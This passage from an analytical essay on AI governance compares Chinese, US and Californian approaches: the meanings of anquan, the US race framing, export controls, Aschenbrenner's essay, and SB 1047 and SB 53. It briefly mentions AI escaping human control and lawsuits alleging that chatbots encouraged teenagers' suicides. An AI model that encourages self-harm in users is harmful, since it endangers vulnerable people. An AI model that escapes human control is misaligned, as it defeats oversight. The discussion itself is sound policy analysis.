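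The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose. Singer and Sheehan call the 2024 document the Basic Security Requirements, while CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, an American translation of the later national standard, uses "Basic Safety Requirements". The full title of that standard contains *anquan* twice, and the translators wrote "Cybersecurity" the first time and "Safety" the second. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* in AI may mean that a chatbot will avoid the subject of Tiananmen or that humans will still be able to switch a model off.

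### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, convinced Chinese leaders that they had nearly caught up. In keeping with the cycle, the state tightened control. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and data hidden in the file. Provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff handed in their passports because they might know state secrets. This resembles the securitisation by routine that Bigo described, since no leader had to give a speech about an existential threat.

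But the economy was still weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in early 2025. In August the State Council adopted a plan to spread AI through six areas, including science and public administration. The plan aims to have AI applications in use across 90% of much of the economy within five years (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Leaders thus chose both growth and control. Singer and Sheehan suggest they could do so partly because a chatbot's mistake about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

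Zeng warned in 2021 that security language could turn China inward and damage its AI industry. The passports and the nervous investors support that warning, though American restrictions on chips and investment did some of the damage. So far, however, the industry has done better than Zeng feared. Chinese companies have given away powerful models that people use all over the world. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing, reports that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the text that AI models processed worldwide in February 2026.

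### How catastrophic risk entered official discussion

For years "AI safety" in China mostly meant controlling content. A few Chinese scientists had worried since the late 2010s that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included the principle that AI should always stay under human control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the small group who took these concerns further, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Like the climate scientists Knaggård studied, they had access to policy-makers and were respected by scientists abroad. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves.

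Chinese scientists signed the 2023 extinction statement, and China's presence at Bletchley Park made catastrophic risk a subject officials could discuss. In July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system of AI safety supervision, in a passage that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity. They used the word *anquan* and did not name the risks. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in the party newspaper about keeping general-purpose models under control. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) judged that such concerns had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to competition with other countries.

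In September 2024 a standards committee connected to the CAC published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the risk that AI escapes human control. Around the start of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those from the Seoul summit. In February 2025 Xue's and Yao's institutions and several others launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British institute, but it does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association largely to be included in international discussions.

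Xi warned the party's leadership in 2025 that AI could bring "unprecedented" risks. The remedies officials discussed were technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so they treated catastrophe as a risk to manage over time. They have used more urgent language about falling behind, which they describe as a threat.

### Beijing's position in late 2026

Job loss was one of several risks in the 2017 plan, but it has since become more prominent because the party fears unrest. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds that fear of mass unemployment has spread from ordinary people to party officials, who also worry about the public's anxiety.

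Abroad, Chinese leaders present AI as something all countries should share and govern together. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* quotes Xi telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI could drive "shared prosperity and common security". HSToday's *Beijing's Campaign to Define the AI Age* describes accompanying proposals for safeguards on frontier models and limits on what AI agents may decide.

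These proposals did not include slowing AI development. In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. This reading was convenient but had some basis, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted the United States to restrict Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

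On 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Chinese ideas about security don't fully explain this position, since President Trump also rejected a slowdown and each government can point to a rival as a reason not to slow down.

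Individual rights against the state have had little place in how China officially defines AI risks. The 2023 measures protect users' privacy from companies and forbid companies to discriminate. They don't protect people whom the police watch with facial recognition or whose questions a chatbot has to refuse, because the official definition doesn't count them as threatened by AI.

### Do three governments mean the same thing by "safety"?

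Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used word patterns to compare official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China. The texts, dated 2023 to 2025, include the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program recorded which terms occurred within 15 tokens of each other, where a token is a word or a fixed phrase such as "high risk". Each term then became a point in a network, with lines between terms that often occurred together. Guo and Zhang calculated three scores:

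- Degree centrality is the share of the other terms to which a term has a line. They read a high score as a sign of what a government thinks the problem is.
- Eigenvector centrality is higher for terms whose neighbours are themselves well connected. They use it to find the machinery that carries out the policy.
- Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures whether two terms occur together more often than chance would predict. It is 0 for chance and 1 for terms that always occur together.

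Normalized pointwise mutual information is NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y), where P(x) is the share of 15-token windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.367), AI system (0.327) | Risk (0.388), AI and right (both 0.367) | *Anquan* (0.286), AI (0.245) |
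| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | Education (0.437), employment and finance (both 0.401) | Generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude from this that Europeans govern AI as a product to certify, Americans as a system to optimise, and the Chinese as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They call the result "structural incommensurability" and argue that cooperation fails even when everyone wants it, because the three governments are regulating different things under the same name.

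The EU AI Act applies to systems that companies put on the market, whereas the Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would learn little from a European certificate about what a chatbot says on Taiwan.

The word patterns are weaker evidence than they seem. A term that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so its link with safety, the strongest in the American column, rests on a single mention. The same is true of the link between safety and "reliability". In the Chinese texts "stability" seems to occur about nine times, nearly always close to *anquan*, but its meaning can vary. Article 13 of the 2023 measures requires providers to offer a safe, stable and continuous service, where "stable" means that the service should not keep crashing. The European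 link between safety and "health" is much firmer, since the two terms share 715 windows.

Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that connects technical matters to political ones. But its degree centrality (it links to 14 of the 49 other terms) is the same as that of "safety" in the other two networks. It ranks first in the Chinese network only because the other terms there have fewer links. Network researchers usually measure bridging with betweenness, which is based on how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, well below the Chinese words for "algorithm" (0.286) and "research and development" (0.298), and below "safety" in Europe (0.093).

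The results also depend on the choice of texts, and Guo and Zhang name only a few of them. The top Chinese terms in the second row look like the vocabulary of the 2025 labelling rules, so one repetitive regulation may account for them. The American texts include Biden's order, which is no longer in force. "Right" has more links in the American network than in the European one, which does not fit well with the idea that Americans think in terms of markets and Europeans in terms of rights. The samples are also small. Judging by the published scores, the program kept only about 2,000 American terms and about 7,400 European ones. The AI Act alone is roughly ten times longer than that, so 15 remaining terms could span a long paragraph of the original text.

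Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe what governments intend, which may differ from what officials do. But even if the word patterns were reliable, they could not show that cooperation is impossible. American and Chinese officials talked past each other in Geneva in May 2024, when the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss AI safety and the Chinese sent mainly diplomats with other priorities. But governments choose whom to send, and rivalry would explain that choice just as well as differences in vocabulary. Chinese, British and American laboratories already test whether models could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Negotiators could agree on such a test and write it into a treaty without first agreeing on what *anquan* means.

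## The race with China in American AI policy, 2016 to 2025

Chinese leaders described AI as a contest in which they had to catch up, while American politicians came to describe it as a race that the United States was leading but could lose. By 2025, American politicians were using this idea to argue for new power stations and limits on chip exports, and against regulation at home. Describing AI as a race makes finishing first the goal and slowness the main fault, without specifying where the finishing line is or what the winner gets.

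### How AI became a race

In October 2016 President Obama's advisers published a report on the future of AI that dealt mostly with domestic questions such as jobs, fairness and safety. The tone changed after July 2017, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later President Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, compared China's shock when an AI program beat the best human Go players to America's shock at Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and in 2021 its members warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade.

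In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University looked for the idea of a race in press coverage of AI. Of the 7.9 million articles they searched, published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, 125,567 mentioned AI. They identified four frames by their typical phrases, such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

| Frame | What AI is | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Peak as a share of AI articles |
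|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 |
| World Without Work | A replacement for workers | 688 | 301 | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | A weapon outside human control | 480 | 96 | 2015 |

In 2020 the Competition frame appeared about as often as the other three together. Killer Robots had been almost as common in 2015, when the campaign for a ban was attracting a lot of attention, but then faded. The number of articles using the Competition frame grew mainly because journalists were writing far more about AI. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames.

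Many of the Competition articles may have had nothing to do with China. Imbrie and colleagues counted rivalry between companies as competition, and the articles mentioned Google more often than any other organisation. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses. The study is therefore good evidence that people liked to describe AI as a contest, but weaker evidence that they meant one between states.

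Federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 emphasized innovation more often than geopolitical rivalry. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 documents from those years that the government had listed as central to its AI strategy. Innovation came up in 59 of them, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. Innovation was the most frequent of the three frames in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four.

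Officials often named ethical concerns but seldom turned them into specific policy. Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements. The problem officials mentioned most was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Fairness, human rights, inequality and similar concerns made up about 16% of all mentions of problems. More than half of the proposed solutions were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. Only ten documents referred to a scandal, disaster or protest, although journalists had reported on wrongful arrests and sexist hiring software.

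Officials often treated ethical concerns as a means to other goals. In one document, Commerce Department officials noted that people who suspected an AI system of bias might be slower to adopt it. Schiff suggests that officials preferred problems with a technical fix, that demands such as redistributive taxes went beyond what American policymakers would accept, and that each agency kept to its own field. The highway safety agency, for example, can deal with a car that fails to brake, but not with inequality. Schiff coded the documents alone and put privacy, safety and trust in a separate "hybrid" category, so the 16% depends partly on one person's judgement. Still, the finding suggests that policymakers were already putting economic growth ahead of ethics before the race with China dominated American policy.

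### Chips, subsidies and permits

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, or equipment for making such chips, to China without a licence. Officials said China was using them to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons and watch its own people. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States now had to keep the largest lead it could.

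The rule covered chips above certain limits on processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, responded by making versions for Chinese customers that exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on these chips, which American officials also banned in October 2023.

Export controls are an ordinary legal tool, and Congress did not have to vote on the new rule. The United States most needed to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments, because companies in their countries make some of the machines that chip factories need. Both governments announced their own restrictions in 2023. American officials had presented the controls as narrow, but by 2026 they were applying them to AI models as well as chips.

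The race also helped supporters of public spending. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included about $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States. Members who would normally have opposed subsidies to profitable companies could vote for them as a defence against China and dependence on Taiwan.

American officials have used the rivalry with China to justify chip sales as well as restrictions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, saying this would "promote continued American AI dominance". A month later President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to China if the government got a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that Chinese companies would otherwise learn to do without American chips. Both administrations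 said they were protecting the American lead, though Biden's officials had wanted to hold China back and Trump's hoped to keep it dependent on American chips.

### Against regulation at home

Vice President Vance gave the new administration's view in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the discussions (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (Washington Times, 2025), and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

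Vance did not name China, but Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, thought the Chinese Communist Party was one of Vance's three intended audiences, along with the European Union and large technology companies. Vance also gave reasons for deregulation unrelated to foreign rivals. He said that rules protect established companies from new competitors and that governments use them to censor opinions they dislike.

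On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the centre's new work was still mostly about security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes its focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing. As in Britain four months earlier, officials dropped the word "safety" and kept the tests for weapons and hacking. The US centre also began to test Chinese models for security flaws and for answers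 that follow Communist Party positions.

Companies had told the White House in March 2025 what they wanted from its AI strategy, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several of their submissions. OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models so that the country would have one framework. Anthropic wanted the government to remove obstacles to rapid adoption and supply more energy, but also to build up its own ability to test powerful models, wherever they were developed.

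OpenAI also argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. It was in a commercial dispute with publishers and authors over such training, and a ruling in their favour would have cost it a great deal of money. Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar argument in his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

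The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July, under the heading "Winning the Race". Axios (2025) read it as a "green light" for industry to move as fast as it wanted. Officials compared AI to the space race and set the aim of "global dominance". Their main proposals were to:

- exempt many data centres from environmental reviews, and offer federal land for them and their power stations;
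- limit some AI funding for states whose AI rules might make it less effective;
- remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risks;
- extend export controls to more parts of the machines that make chips, and explore ways to check where advanced chips are;
- promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

In the plan, officials proposed new safeguards as well as rules to abolish. They wanted frontier models tested to see whether they could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Officials could still justify new duties if they could describe a danger as a threat to national security. Discrimination by hiring software was hard to describe that way, since the victims are American job applicants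 and no adversary is involved.

At a Senate hearing on the plan in September 2025 (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026), Senator Ted Cruz called the race "existential to the future of the American economy, and frankly, our values". This was close to a securitising move, but the bill he introduced that week would only have let companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, on condition that they limited risks to health and consumers. Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, accepted the need to compete but objected that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in research grants and so damaged the country's ability to keep up.

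### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". The title of his article refers to mutually assured destruction, because each government relaxes its rules for fear of the other and both end up less secure. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

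1. A lead lasts long enough to be useful. Abiri replies that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. Regulation slows developers down. Abiri thinks clear rules can help them, because companies that do not know what they are liable for hesitate to invest.
3. Moving faster makes the country safer. Abiri expects the reverse, with more disinformation and hacking at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

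If an early lead were decisive, each government would have reason to relax its safety rules whatever the other did, and only an agreement that both could verify would stop them. Abiri argues that if leads instead disappear within months, a government is better off keeping its rules even when its rival drops them.

The first reply to the race argument is good but incomplete. A lead of a few months may matter little for most purposes, but it could matter in a war, or if AI began to speed up its own development. The strength of the second reply depends on which rules are meant. A large developer can report a test result at little expense, but it could lose the market if it had to wait a year for a licence. Abiri says investment flows towards regulated markets. However, the European Union has the most detailed AI law and much less investment than the United States, though scarce capital is also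 a cause.

The deregulation is also probably not mutual. Abiri cites the softer rules for generative AI that China adopted in July 2023, but a weak economy helps to explain those rules, and Chinese officials have since added new ones. China was tightening its approach while the Trump administration relaxed its own.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a related argument about the armed forces. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed judging the safety of nuclear power stations against an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that experts in a democracy should estimate the risk, and that the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much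 is acceptable, and use the race to justify putting models that would fail traditional safety tests into military systems. An unreliable model could then give China an advantage. They are less convincing when they include AI safety organisations among those promoting the race, because many of these organisations want development to slow down.

### Chinese capabilities and military uses

Supporters of the race frame answer that China is a real rival, even if companies gain by mentioning it. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as becoming "intelligent", and its armed forces have bought AI for drones, intelligence analysis and command systems. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a Meta model that anyone could download, into a tool for military intelligence. Police in Xinjiang have used facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly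 Muslim minority.

These facts support restrictions on what the Chinese armed forces and police can buy, but they are a much weaker case for loosening rules in the United States. Requiring a company to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons does not help China build better drones, and a law on model theft would make it harder for Chinese spies to copy American models. The Llama case also counts against the Action Plan's support for open-weight models, since export controls on chips cannot stop anyone from downloading them. Officials accepted that risk because they wanted the rest of the world to build on American models rather than Chinese ones.

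### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*. The essay, about 165 pages long, is the fullest argument that the race is a matter of survival. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power and algorithms have improved at a steady rate. If they continue to do so, AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027.
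2. Millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and produce AI far more capable than any human.
3. A country with such superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons.
4. AI companies guard their secrets so badly that China could steal them at the critical moment.
5. The American government will therefore have to take charge of development, as it did of the atomic bomb.

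Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger that AI could escape human control, but he thinks researchers can solve the problem if a lead over China gives them time. The United States could spend an extra six months on safety if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so his first step looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024.

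The essay has nearly all the usual parts of a securitising move. The referent objects are the United States and "the free world", the threat is a China with superintelligence, and the way out is a secret government project within a few years. Aschenbrenner had no official position, and he was starting an investment fund that stood to gain from an AI boom. But AI researchers and people in Washington read the essay. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. There is no public evidence that the essay prompted the recommendation, and Congress had not created such a programme by the end of 2025.

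Critics, drawing on Sears's work on why great powers put the nation first, object that Aschenbrenner sets out to save the nation rather than humanity. He uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone, while three describe the race with China. He dismisses a pause in development in a few words, then treats the race as a reason nobody can pause.

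The critics also doubt that a government would use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but it continued after Allied investigators found that Germany had no bomb. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a rival would also have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished its project.

These objections show that Aschenbrenner passed over alternatives too quickly, but not that the alternatives would work. An agreement to slow down would need inspections that both governments trust, and the Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. His advice to protect models from theft is sound even if racing China is a mistake, because stolen models would make it harder for governments to control a technology that threatens everyone.

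### Cause or justification?

Most policies that politicians have defended as part of the race also had supporters with other reasons to want them.

| Policy | Argument from the race | Other reasons and interests | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | China must not have the best computing power | Long-standing concern about China's armed forces, but opposition from Nvidia | In force since 2022, with some relaxation in 2025 |
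| Chip subsidies | The country cannot depend on Taiwan | Chipmakers, and states that wanted factories | Passed in 2022 |
| Faster permits | China builds power stations more quickly | Energy companies and many Republicans, since long before ChatGPT | Begun by presidential order |
| A ban on state AI laws | Fifty sets of rules slow developers down | AI companies | Rejected in the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| More research grants | Scientists keep the country ahead | Universities and most Democrats | Cuts instead |

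Deregulation owed more to the change of government than to the race with China. In October 2023, Biden's officials tightened the chip controls and Biden signed an executive order on AI that imposed reporting duties on developers. They evidently saw no contradiction between competing with China and regulating at home. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The passage did not mention China. Trump revoked the order a week before DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors.

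The race frame explains the chip controls better. Lobbying by industry cannot account for them, because they cost an important American company billions of dollars in sales. Sullivan had also publicly changed the aim from a limited lead to the largest possible one. The United States also needed the capability to impose the controls, which it had only because it and its allies made nearly all the equipment that advanced chip factories need.

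On other questions, the race frame influenced which aims politicians could admit to more than which policies they chose. The four senators who opened the September 2025 hearing, two from each party, all wanted the United States to lead in AI or compete successfully, and none proposed slowing AI development. The United States could still cooperate with China on narrower questions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

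## American state laws: catastrophe, transparency and child protection

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written most American rules for AI companies. California's rules matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Wiener defined the problem in SB 1047 as a catastrophe that developers had a duty to prevent, but in SB 53 he defined it largely as a lack of public information.

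Meanwhile, technology companies were asking Congress to stop states from passing any such laws. They came close in 2025, but lost after opponents shifted the debate to children, musicians and states' powers.

### Two bills by one senator

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Courts could have compared a company's precautions with those of its rivals, much as they do in other negligence cases.

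In SB 53, legislators were still concerned about catastrophe but defined the problem differently. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they noted that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them told the public enough. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

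| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
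| Before training | Protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol | No separate duties |
| Before release | Test the model, add safeguards, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit and a new state board | None, but companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
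| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Fines under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for the next if the model's training had cost $100 million in computing. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model by spies if it clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, while SB 53 counts a theft as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

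SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined for breaking it. But each developer writes its own framework, so one that promises little has little risk of being fined for breaking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

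### Supporters and opponents

| | Supporters and their case | Opponents and their case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | AI company employees, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic: the models could do severe harm, and companies are able to test for it | OpenAI, business groups, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor: liability would slow innovation, and the rules should be national |
| SB 53 | Anthropic, unions, AI safety groups and children's groups: companies should be open about risks and keep their promises | Business groups: the law covers the wrong developers, exposes secrets and punishes paperwork errors |

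In a letter quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), employees of AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm. OpenAI said California's SB 1047 could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared SB 1047 to a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car. This was an exaggeration, since the bill required only reasonable care. The comparison works better for open-weight models, because their developers cannot control what other people train them to do, yet the bill covered many modified copies. The Chamber also applied the argument about the race with China to a state law, warning that weakening Californian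 companies would let other countries dominate AI.

By 2025 the largest companies had softened their opposition. Industry Insider, a trade publication, counts Meta and OpenAI among the loudest opponents of SB 53, but after Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased". Lima-Strong (2025) reports both statements in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, and notes that trade groups to which some of these companies belong had asked Newsom for another veto. Membership in such groups means that a company can welcome a law in its own name even though its trade association opposed it.

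### The veto and the expert report

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored where people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions.

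The first point gained support four months later, when DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had taken far less computing power than the bill's threshold. The second point is weaker. The setting in which a model is used matters a great deal for hiring software, but a model that can help design a virus is dangerous whatever use its developer markets it for.

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the report's main arguments in an analysis of SB 53. The working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. It recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments,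 that outsiders evaluate them, and that companies and users report incidents. It also advised against using company size to decide who must comply, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build risky models.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report more closely, but the final law departs from it in two important ways. Legislators removed independent audits and made most of the duties depend on a company's revenue.

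### A new frame or weaker duties?

SB 53 described the problem differently from SB 1047 and also made different demands of companies, so its success alone cannot show which change mattered. The state Senate votes reveal little, because senators passed both bills almost unanimously (SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0) and the governor decided the outcome.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 cannot explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and is even narrower because of its revenue test. The argument for SB 53 was not entirely new either. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that with SB 1047 he was only asking companies to carry out safety tests they had already promised. His office said much the same about SB 53 a year later.

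The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence because they changed the bill's duties but not its frame. The Assembly committee had already approved a transparency-focused version by 10 votes to 0. Legislators then weakened it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped the audits, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. If the new frame had been enough, companies would have had less reason to keep pushing for changes and Wiener less reason to accept them.

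New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to California's SB 53.

On 13 October 2025, Newsom also acted on two chatbot bills that supporters presented as child protection. Parents had sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Newsom signed a bill that requires companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, to respond safely when users mention suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably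 encourage self-harm, because he thought it might amount to a complete ban.

This suggests that weaker duties were probably necessary for SB 53 to pass, but they may not have been sufficient, because federal policy had also changed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had pointed to the work of the US AI Safety Institute. By September 2025, Biden's AI order was no longer in force and the institute had a new name. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, cited the absence of national safety standards as a reason for California to act.

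The new frame still helped. The experts' report allowed Newsom to support a law on catastrophic risk without seeming to reverse himself, and disclosure was easy for companies that already published their safety frameworks. The frame is also hard to separate completely from the law's duties, because defining the problem as missing information rules out most of the stronger remedies.

Arguments about child protection also helped SB 53, though the law contains no rules about children. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a letter from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, who wrote that children might be living in "a safer, healthier world" if social media had begun with such guardrails. The comparison is persuasive because many parents regret how late governments acted on social media. But if a chatbot encouraged one teenager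 to commit suicide, the harm would fall far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### How AI becomes a party issue

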